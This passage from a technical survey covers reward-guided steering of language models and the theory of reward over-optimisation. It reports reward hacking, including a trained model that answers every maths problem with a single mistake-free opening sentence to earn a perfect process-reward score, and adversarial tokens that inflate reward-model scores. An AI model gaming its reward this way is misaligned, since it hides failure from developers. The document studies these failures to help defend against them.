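Here ψ, the "twist", is an estimate of exp(V/λ). (If another model proposes the tokens, the weight also corrects for the difference between its probabilities and the base model's.) The method resamples the population, copying responses with large weights and dropping those with small ones. At the last token, it replaces the estimate with the actual exp(r/λ), so with enough partial responses the final sample approaches the tilted distribution even if earlier twists were inaccurate. Bad twists waste computation, and with a small population they can eliminate a good response early. In ARGS, an error in scoring partial text directly affects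 the output. Neither method can correct an error in the reward for the finished response.

Hand-written rewards vary just as much in how well they judge unfinished text. A rule that bans a word can reject a text as soon as the word appears, and a syntax checker can often reject a program halfway through. But half a program usually fails every unit test, however good it is. Kanai and colleagues note that Loula and others, in earlier work on controlling text by importance sampling, used task-specific functions of this kind instead of a reward model. Good results there depend on having a rule that can judge unfinished text, which an off-the-shelf reward model may not be able to do.

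### Step-level reward models

Developers can train a process reward model to score a mathematical solution at the end of each step. Such a model should suit search and decoding better than one that has seen only finished answers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open process reward models, two versions of Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Skywork estimates the probability of eventually solving the problem, so the researchers used its score at the last step as the score of the solution. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest score over all steps.

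They first edited solutions and recorded how the scores changed. Rewording a step or making it longer moved the average score of either 7-billion-parameter model by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what a good scorer should do. When they changed the numbers in the question and left the solution alone, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. Deleting the question altogether lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, so both models gave much of their credit to text that looked like a solution, whatever the problem was. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which model is better at noticing a solution to the wrong question.)

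Next, the team used the scores as the only reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out why the reward rose, they had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model averaged 0.246. They conclude that 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing but evidently didn't come from correct mathematics either.

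With the Qwen reward, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model trained to find the first mistake gives it a perfect score. A value for partial text has to predict how the finished response will turn out, but the Qwen score measures whether the text contains a mistake so far. A method that treats this score as a value will favour responses that delay the difficult steps.

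The experiment was a difficult test for the reward models because a language model of this size solves almost no AIME problems, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger language model might have improved with the same rewards. Still, the learned reward models gave a score of one to "Alright, let's solve this problem", which an exact check of the final answer would have scored zero.

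### Following the gradient

A gradient can save a lot of sampling because it shows how to change the model's activations to raise the score. PPLM, from the previous section, can use gradients because its word-list reward, the total probability of the listed words, is differentiable. Unit tests give no useful gradient, since a program either passes or fails and a very small change to the activations usually doesn't change the result. A differentiable learned reward makes gradient methods possible on such tasks.

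The danger is that the gradient leads uphill on the score whether or not quality is improving. Tiwari and colleagues measured how steep the wrong paths can be. They took eight flawed AIME solutions and used gradients to search for 100 extra tokens that would raise the average score. Then they added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to other problems:

| Reward model | Score before | Score with the added tokens |
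|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens that fooled the smallest model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The two larger models resisted, but sixteen solutions are a small sample, and both models had other weaknesses. When the researchers optimised a free vector instead of real tokens, a single vector raised the smallest model's score substantially. This attack is a worst case for steering, because it changes the reward model's input directly, while a steering method can only change what the language model writes.

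RE-Control, the method of Kong and colleagues, gets its gradient from a value function. Writing sₜ for the language model's internal state at token t, they train a network of two or three layers so that

V(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁)] before the end of the response, and V = r(x, y) at the end

This is a Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the average value of the states that follow it. The training data consist of about 160,000 prompts with one response each from the unsteered model. When the model later writes a response, RE-Control adds a vector uₜ to the state. The vector starts at zero and takes repeated steps uphill:

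uₜ ← uₜ + a · ∇V(sₜ + uₜ)

where a is the step size. On Vicuna, the team used 30 steps per token with a = 0.5.

The reward needs no gradient here, because only the value network has to be differentiable. Kong and colleagues point out that the reward could be a rule, such as 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 otherwise. The method is also fast, taking 0.85 hours to steer Vicuna through the test prompts, compared with 32 for controlled decoding and 47 for ARGS. With a learned reward, however, following the gradient may not improve the response, because the reward model may misjudge the response and the value network may mispredict the reward. The network has also seen only states from unsteered text, so each gradient step moves the state further from its training data. Small steps limit this problem. When the researchers made the steps too large, the reward fell, and strong enough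 steering reduced the diversity and relevance of the text to nearly zero.

Other teams have since reported mixed results for RE-Control. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which RE-Control ignores, and reports consistent improvements. When Kanai and colleagues tested RE-Control with Eurus as the reward, its text became highly repetitive for all three base models on Anthropic's prompts. The scale of the reward may be one reason. The gradient of V grows in proportion to the reward, and Kanai and colleagues seem to have kept the step size from the original code, although Eurus scores on a much larger scale. But RE-Control with Eurus produced varied text on SHP, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

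### MISVO step by step

The activation method of Entesari and colleagues, called MISVO (for "minimally invasive steering vector optimization"), uses a gradient without requiring one from the reward. At each position t, the base model computes a last internal state hₜ, and its output layer, with weights W and b, turns this into probabilities for the next token. MISVO adds a vector uₜ just before the output layer:

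probabilities = softmax(W(hₜ + uₜ) + b)

where softmax is the function that converts logits into probabilities. Every prompt gets its own set of vectors, one for each of up to 512 positions. The vector for position 40 is the same whatever the model wrote in positions 1 to 39, which limits how precisely the method can steer.

The vectors start at zero, and each round then goes as follows.

1. The steered model writes K responses, and the reward scores each one. Call the scores R₁ to R_K.
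2. For each response, MISVO subtracts the average score of the other K − 1 responses, R̄ᵢ. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the differences are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3.
3. It estimates the gradient of the average reward with respect to each vector:

 gₜ = (1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) · Wᵀ(eₜⁱ − pₜⁱ)

eₜⁱ is a list with a 1 for the token that response i contains at position t and 0 for all others, and pₜⁱ is the list of probabilities the steered model gave. The formula makes tokens from better-than-average responses more likely and tokens from worse ones less likely. The method then updates the vectors with uₜ ← uₜ + η(gₜ − λFₜuₜ), where η is the step size and λFₜuₜ is the gradient of a penalty for leaving the base model.

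After the last round, MISVO returns the best response from all rounds. In the experiments, MISVO and best-of-n each use 256 samples in total for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

The penalty replaces the KL divergence, whose gradient is hard to estimate for a whole response. Changing one token changes all the text that may follow, and sampling can only measure this effect with a lot of noise. Entesari and colleagues instead use the fact that, for a small vector, the KL divergence at a single token is approximately

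½ uₜᵀFₜuₜ, with Fₜ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p holds the base model's probabilities. This is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its base probability. If the vector raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the penalty is zero. A penalty on the length of the vector, like the one in RE-Control's objective, would charge for this harmless change as well.

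The approximation works only for small steps. If two tokens have equal probability, raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.005, almost exactly the true divergence. With changes of 1, the penalty is 0.50 and the true divergence is 0.33. The paper proves that its gradient matches that of the full KL divergence for small vectors, but says that this guarantees nothing for large ones.

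The vectors do become large. On 100 SHP prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the team added up the KL divergence over all tokens, using text that the base model had written:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |
| AISP | 9.28 | 304 |
| MISVO without a penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO reached the highest reward with much less movement than the other methods, so the penalty was useful. But its movement of 47.5 is still far beyond the range in which the approximation is accurate. Best-of-256 has a divergence of at most about 4.5 by the formula given earlier, although the two figures measure slightly different things. A reward model reliable enough for best-of-n may not be reliable enough for a method that moves this far.

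### Unit tests against a learned reward

MISVO and AISP both use only the scores of finished responses, so either can take a hand-written or a learned reward without modification. Entesari and colleagues ran them with both. On MBPP+, a set of Python problems of which the team used 120, the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. On 500 SHP prompts, the reward was the score of Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model with 0.6 billion parameters. The figures are averages over three runs, and those for AISP on MBPP+ are for λ = 0.1, the better of two settings:

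| Base model | SHP: best-of-n | SHP: AISP | SHP: MISVO | MBPP+: best-of-n | MBPP+: AISP | MBPP+: MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

AISP beat best-of-n on all four models under the learned reward, but under unit tests it lost on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. MISVO did at least as well as best-of-n everywhere, though it only tied on Llama 3 with unit tests. A team that tested AISP with only one of these rewards would have had good reason to adopt it or drop it, depending on which reward it used.

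The reversal is suggestive, but the differences on MBPP+ are small. Each problem counts for 0.8 percentage points, so AISP's losses amount to about three problems out of 120. The standard deviation across the three runs was as high as 2.7 points.

If the reversal is real, ties may help explain it, though neither paper tests this. Every pass rate in the experiment corresponds, after rounding, to a whole number of problems out of 360 (120 problems in three runs), which suggests that the selected programs nearly always passed all their tests or none. On a hard problem, all the programs in the first round may fail. MISVO's gradient is then zero, so its vectors stay at zero and it keeps sampling from the base model, as best-of-n does. AISP gives all the failures equal weight, so its new mean is an average of random vectors and it drifts away from the base model without learning anything. A learned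 reward rarely produces exact ties, so AISP nearly always has a ranking to follow, though the ranking may be wrong.

The scale of the reward may also contribute. If one program out of 16 passes in the first round, AISP gives it 15% of the weight at λ = 1 and 99.9% at λ = 0.1. The smaller value did slightly better on all three models, but these were the only two values tried. MISVO used the same λ and step size on both tasks, although its reward could vary by at most 1 on MBPP+ and by much more on SHP. Multiplying every reward by ten changes MISVO's update in the same way as making the step size ten times larger and the penalty ten times weaker. So the comparison also changed how strongly each method steered.

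The tasks also differ, and a method could suit writing short Python functions better than answering Reddit questions, or the reverse, under any reward. Kanai and colleagues provide some evidence that code is not the problem for AISP. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, they steered Llama 3 8B with UltraRM and used unit tests only to grade the result. AISP solved 41.4% of the problems and best-of-n solved 34.1%. With Eurus and longer responses, the figures were 43.9% and 39.0%. So AISP was ahead on code with a learned reward and behind with unit tests, though the two teams used different problems, settings and sample sizes. A clean test would use one set of programming problems, run each method once with unit tests as the reward and once with a learned reward, and grade all the programs with a separate set of tests.

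Skywork-Reward-V2 both steered and graded the SHP responses, so AISP's lead there may not mean better answers.

Kanai and colleagues' main experiments give some idea of how much this matters, because UltraRM graded all the final responses, including those that Eurus had steered. Across three base models and two datasets, AISP's average lead over best-of-n was 0.53 points when UltraRM both steered and graded. When Eurus steered and UltraRM graded, the average lead fell to 0.20, but AISP was still ahead in all six cases. GPT-4, comparing 100 pairs of responses for each case, also favoured AISP more often than not, usually by a modest margin. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to judges that had not steered the search. Kanai and colleagues did not report the gains in Eurus's own score, so it is unclear what share of them failed to carry over.

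## Why steering by an imperfect score can lower quality

Premise 3, that a high learned score means high quality in the responses the method steers the model toward, is never exactly true, because every learned reward has errors. Many of these errors do little harm. Whether steering lowers quality depends on which responses are mis-scored and how strongly the method steers, as a few small calculations show.

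### Noise that only wastes effort

Suppose the learned score S of a response is its true quality X plus an error Z. Across the base model's responses, X and Z are independent and normally distributed, X has mean μ, and Z averages zero. To find the expected quality of a response with a given score, write

X − μ = k(S − μ) + R

and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with S. This requires k = Cov(X, S)/Var(S), where the covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Because the error is independent of quality, Cov(X, S) = Var(X) and Var(S) = Var(X) + Var(Z). For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent, so R averages zero at every score. This leaves

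E[X | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Each extra point of score therefore raises expected quality by a fixed fraction of a point. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so a higher score always means higher expected quality.

Selecting with a noisy score wastes samples. If quality is normally distributed, picking the best of 16 samples with an exact score raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and picking the best of 100 raises it by 2.51. If the score adds independent normal noise with the same variance as quality, picking the best of 16 raises quality by only 1.25, and it takes about 100 samples to get back to 1.77.

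Gao and colleagues give this formula and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that the formula can't explain why the gold reward rose and then fell in their experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which steering leads the model to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

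### The true gain as a covariance

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for what steering does to true quality. Write q for the true reward, r for the learned one and w for the normalised weight in the tilted distribution:

w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/λ) / E₀[exp(r(x, y)/λ)]

where E₀ is the average over the base model's responses. The average true reward after steering is therefore E₀[q · w]. Since w averages one, subtracting the base model's average true reward gives

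true gain = E₀[q · w] − E₀[q] · E₀[w] = Cov₀(q, w)

Steering improves quality if the responses it makes more likely tend to be better than average, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. A response's weight grows exponentially with its learned score, so a rare response with a very high score can dominate the covariance.

When we measure the same reward that we optimise, the gain also equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the base and steered models in both directions. This sum is never negative, so ideal steering can't lower the learned score, but it can lower true quality.

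Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compare steering by the learned reward r with steering by the true reward q. If the error on a response is N = r − q, using the learned reward multiplies that response's weight by a further factor of exp(N/λ) before normalisation. An error of 6 multiplies the weight by 20 at λ = 2, by 403 at λ = 1 and by about 163,000 at λ = 0.5. They conclude that the loss in true reward grows as the errors get larger and as λ gets smaller.

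Even large errors in the score lower the quality of the tilted distribution only if they favour worse responses. An error that is the same for every response cancels. Independent noise N also leaves quality unchanged at a given λ, provided the average of exp(N/λ) is finite, because it multiplies the weights of good and bad responses by the same factor on average. The noise does move the model further from the base model, and in the example with equal variances it doubles the KL divergence.

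The covariance involves only the base model's responses, so a developer could in principle estimate the effect of steering beforehand. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the gain in the learned score this way for summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model and for the safety of answers by a 7-billion-parameter model. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ needed more. Estimating the gain in the true score also requires true scores for the samples, and rare errors make the estimate unreliable, as the following example shows.

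### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of a base model's responses to some prompt are ordinary, 39.9% are good and 0.1% are flattering nonsense. The learned reward is exact for the first two groups, but it gives the nonsense a score of 4 when its true value is −2. At λ = 1 the tilted distribution works out as follows:

| Response | Base share | True reward | Learned reward | Weight, exp(learned reward) | Share × weight | Steered share |
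|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 34.5% |
| Good | 39.9% | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.085 | 62.4% |
| Flattering nonsense | 0.1% | −2 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.055 | 3.1% |

The products add up to 1.739, and dividing each by this sum gives the steered shares. Steering raises the average true reward from 0.399 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.397 to 0.624 − 2 × 0.031 = 0.561, a gain of 0.16. With the exact reward, the nonsense would have a weight of exp(−2) = 0.14 and practically disappear. Good responses would make up 1.085/1.685 = 64.4%, and the average true reward would rise by 0.25.

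At λ = 0.5, the weights of good responses and nonsense rise to 7.39 and 2,981. The three products are then 0.600, 2.948 and 2.981, so nonsense makes up 45.7% of the output and good responses 45.2%. The average true reward is 0.452 − 2 × 0.457 = −0.46, a loss of 0.86. The same calculation for λ = 2 completes the comparison:

| λ | Share of nonsense | Gain in learned score | True gain, learned reward | True gain, exact reward |
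|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 3.1% | +0.35 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | +1.87 | −0.86 | +0.43 |

The covariance shows that the nonsense responses cause the reversal. At λ = 1, they contribute −0.073 to the true gain, while the ordinary and good responses together contribute +0.237. At λ = 0.5, the nonsense contributes −1.092, while the contribution from the other responses is almost unchanged at +0.233. As λ falls, the true gain peaks just above λ = 1 and disappears by about λ = 0.69, but the learned score keeps rising.

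A developer who looked at a thousand responses from this base model would have a 37% chance of seeing no nonsense, and would then estimate the true gain at λ = 0.5 to be about +0.43 instead of −0.86.

The example also assumes that the steering method reaches the tilted distribution exactly, and real methods may do better or worse. Best-of-n returns nonsense whenever one of the n samples contains it. The gain in true reward peaks at +0.57 with ten samples, far above the most that the tilted distribution achieves with the same learned reward, because best-of-n is no more likely to return nonsense that scores 4 than it would be if the nonsense scored, say, 1.1. But the chance of drawing nonsense grows with n. With about 225 samples or more, the result is worse than not steering, and with 1,024, the number that Kanai and colleagues used, the true reward falls by 1.32.

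Training with policy gradients, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods for language models, may take a long time to find the nonsense. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with exact gradients and a single prompt. If the responses share no features, the logit of each one grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average learned reward)

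so its own probability limits how fast it can grow. In the example, this rate starts at 0.399 × 0.597 = 0.238 for good responses and 0.001 × 3.597 = 0.0036 for nonsense, which is 66 times slower. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect training of a fixed length. However, the probability that counts as sufficiently small shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Real responses also share features, so rewarding mild flattery in common responses could make the flattering nonsense more likely too.

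### Errors with heavy tails

Independent noise cancelled out earlier only because the average of exp(N/λ) was finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors for which it is infinite at every λ. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

exp(at) · P(N > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0

which means that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed. A power law, such as P(N > t) = 1/t³, is heavy-tailed.

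They prove that if the base model's learned scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses now contribute at least c to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly

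(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

For c = 1, a power law and an exponential distribution give very different results:

| Threshold t | Power law: gain in score | Power law: KL (nats) | Exponential: gain in score | Exponential: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Under the power law (here P(score > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1), raising the threshold lets the policy achieve the same gain in learned score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, and a larger c then gives a larger gain. Under the exponential distribution, which is just barely light-tailed, the divergence required approaches one nat. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the base model can't be much better than it, however high its learned score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic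 Goodhart. In their theorem, the steered model's true quality doesn't improve, whereas in the worked example it fell well below its starting level.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. When a developer subtracts a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, the authors expect both the reward and the divergence to grow, so quality can improve. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when the developer caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a target. Once the average score is high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it further, and lowering quality frees some of the allowed divergence. This part of the argument is informal. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but clipping a reward can discard real differences in quality.

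They also prove that weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Light and heavy tails also lead to different results when the developer simply keeps the responses whose score exceeds a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of high quality.

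The assumption that error is independent of quality is the weaker one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and only responses within one standard deviation of average have any error. That error is also normal, with a mean of zero at every level of quality and a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails, but it varies more than quality does, so the highest scores come almost entirely from near-average responses with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the responses above it returns to the base model's average. A reward model could behave similarly if it scored excellent and terrible answers accurately but often made large errors on mediocre ones.

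To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens did not clearly fit either case. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was a very poor exploit under a KL penalty.

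This suggests light tails, but the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they measured scores, not errors. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so no tail is literally heavy, but steering can still cause the same problem if the scores look heavy-tailed over the range it can reach. The researchers think the fall that Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on quality, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

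In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them, which they did by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. This preserves the order of the responses but drastically changes the tilted distribution.

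Replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. In one version, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the nonsense in the worked example would get 4 times the weight of a good response, compared with 20 times in the tilted distribution at λ = 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the learned score can rise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that true quality rises with the score.

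### Rewards that could never mislead

A stricter approach is to look for imperfect rewards that are safe to optimise by any method and to any degree. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Let J(π) be a policy's average reward. A learned reward r and a true reward q are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

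J_r(π) < J_r(π′) but J_q(π) > J_q(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the learned reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no plan scores higher than another on this reward and lower on the true one.

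The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9, and its work is worth 1.9 to the owner. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and always cleans the attic, its reward rises to 1, but the value of its work falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if raising the average of one can never lower the average of the other. They prove that if policies can assign any probabilities to outcomes, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is linear in these probabilities, so a small change in them can nearly always raise one reward and lower the other. The result still holds when only almost optimal or almost deterministic policies are considered.

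Language models choose their responses at random, so the result applies to them. For a single prompt, a learned reward can rank all policies correctly only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any other useful reward is hackable. This includes almost every hand-written reward, and even the score with independent normal noise that never caused a fall in quality. A reward is hackable if some change to the model would raise the score and lower quality, but a given method may never make that change. The authors call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it takes into account excellent responses that get low scores, which optimisation is unlikely to find.

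The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. As long as the policies don't all behave identically, some imperfect, non-constant reward is unhackable. A team choosing among twenty finished models could have a reward that never ranks a worse model above a better one, but it would have to know the models' true quality ranking to confirm this.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition. It counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it judges reward hacking by comparison with that policy. In the worked example, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.93 with the true one under the base model, so it easily qualifies. Steering with λ = 1 improves on the base model, while steering with λ = 0.5 does worse than the base model and counts as reward hacking. This definition is closer to what a developer wants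 to know, but a high correlation before steering doesn't rule out a bad result afterwards.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Reward models are usually tested on whether they pick the better of two responses. The learned reward in the worked example would do very well on this test, choosing correctly 99.6% of the time when the pairs come from the base model and differ in true quality. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 6² = 0.036.

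A more accurate reward model can do more damage. Suppose the nonsense is a hundred times rarer, at one response in 100,000, but has a learned score of 12. Accuracy rises to 99.996% and the mean squared error falls to 0.002. But at λ = 1 the nonsense has a weight of exp(12), or about 163,000, so it makes up 49% of the steered model's output. The true reward falls by 1.05, whereas the less accurate reward model raised it by 0.16 at the same λ. An error test weights each response by how often the base model writes it, and steering changes those frequencies.

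A sufficiently small error does give a guarantee. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by using the learned reward instead of the exact one is at most

(W/λ) · (standard deviation of q) · (root mean squared error of r)

where the last two factors are measured over the base model's responses. They use the bound to argue for averaging several reward models. W is a limit on how much steering can multiply the probability of any response. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most exp(2B/λ), and it is also at most one divided by the probability of the least likely response.

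In the original worked example at λ = 1, the second limit gives W = 1,000, so the loss is at most 1,000 × 0.495 × 0.19, or about 94. True rewards in that example range only from −2 to 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A real language model's least likely response is far rarer than one in a thousand, so the guarantee would usually be useful only if the error were extremely small.

A reward model can also have large errors that don't affect its training loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which labellers compare answers with step-by-step reasoning only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Adding 2 points to every reasoning answer and subtracting 2 from every direct one doesn't change the difference within any compared pair, so the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. If the base model writes both types equally often and their true rewards have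 the same distribution, steering at λ = 1 will produce 98% reasoning answers with the shifted reward, compared with 50% with the exact one. This will lower quality where direct answers are better. The problem comes from how the developers choose pairs, so more labels would reveal the shift only if some of them compared a reasoning answer with a direct one.

Accuracy also gives little information about how quickly a reward model will improve the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there is a reward model at the higher level that improves true reward much more slowly than one at the lower level. The more accurate model is slower because it gives the initial policy's responses scores that are too similar, so it may be the worse choice for training.

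Some errors in the reward even help. Shang and colleagues show that policy gradients can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre responses if these are initially more likely than the best ones. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre responses a low score can keep the policy from getting stuck on them. Hand-written rewards that give partial credit for nearly correct answers may likewise slow training if the model is much more likely to write those than fully correct ones.

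The same team used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight each ranking mistake by its expected harm to training. Across several datasets and model families, these measures usually predicted a language model's quality after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

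## How much optimisation a learned reward can support

In the worked example of the previous section, true quality peaked at a λ just above 1 and fell as steering grew stronger. To find that peak for a real reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of responses at many steering strengths. Having people judge them all would be too slow and expensive. People also can't score each version of a model during training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. Many studies of over-optimisation therefore use a large reward model instead of human judges.

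### The gold-and-proxy design

As the first section described, Gao and colleagues used a large, fixed reward model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxies on the labels, and checked the steered responses against the large model's gold score. The large model always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner. The proxy learns only from these labels, not the gold scores, just as an ordinary reward model learns only from raters' choices. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size is meant to imitate this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise cites the size gap to justify using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place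 of human labellers. The gap makes the proxy likely to misjudge the gold reward, but its mistakes may not resemble those a reward model makes about human preferences.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 of their 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then steered a GPT-3 model of 1.2 billion parameters with best-of-n and with PPO. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and R for the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. The curves they fitted were

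best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. The PPO curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried predicted new data less well. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or 5.9 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold scores accurately.

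Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values chosen for easy arithmetic). The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where it equals α²/4β = 1. This point corresponds to 4 nats, or about 148 samples. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 16 nats, which would take best-of-n about 24 million samples to reach.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger proxies supported stronger steering. The size of the steered model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

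PPO took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more to reach the point where the score began to fall. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run at that divergence. The researchers compare this to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

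The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Extra passes over the same data didn't help. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 that comes from always predicting a tie. Four passes gave 0.684 and no change in gold score, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold score. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

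### A limit set by the preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula for the largest gain in gold reward. They start from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses admissible as answers. The base model chooses among these without regard to reward. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, then no method can gain more than

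σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

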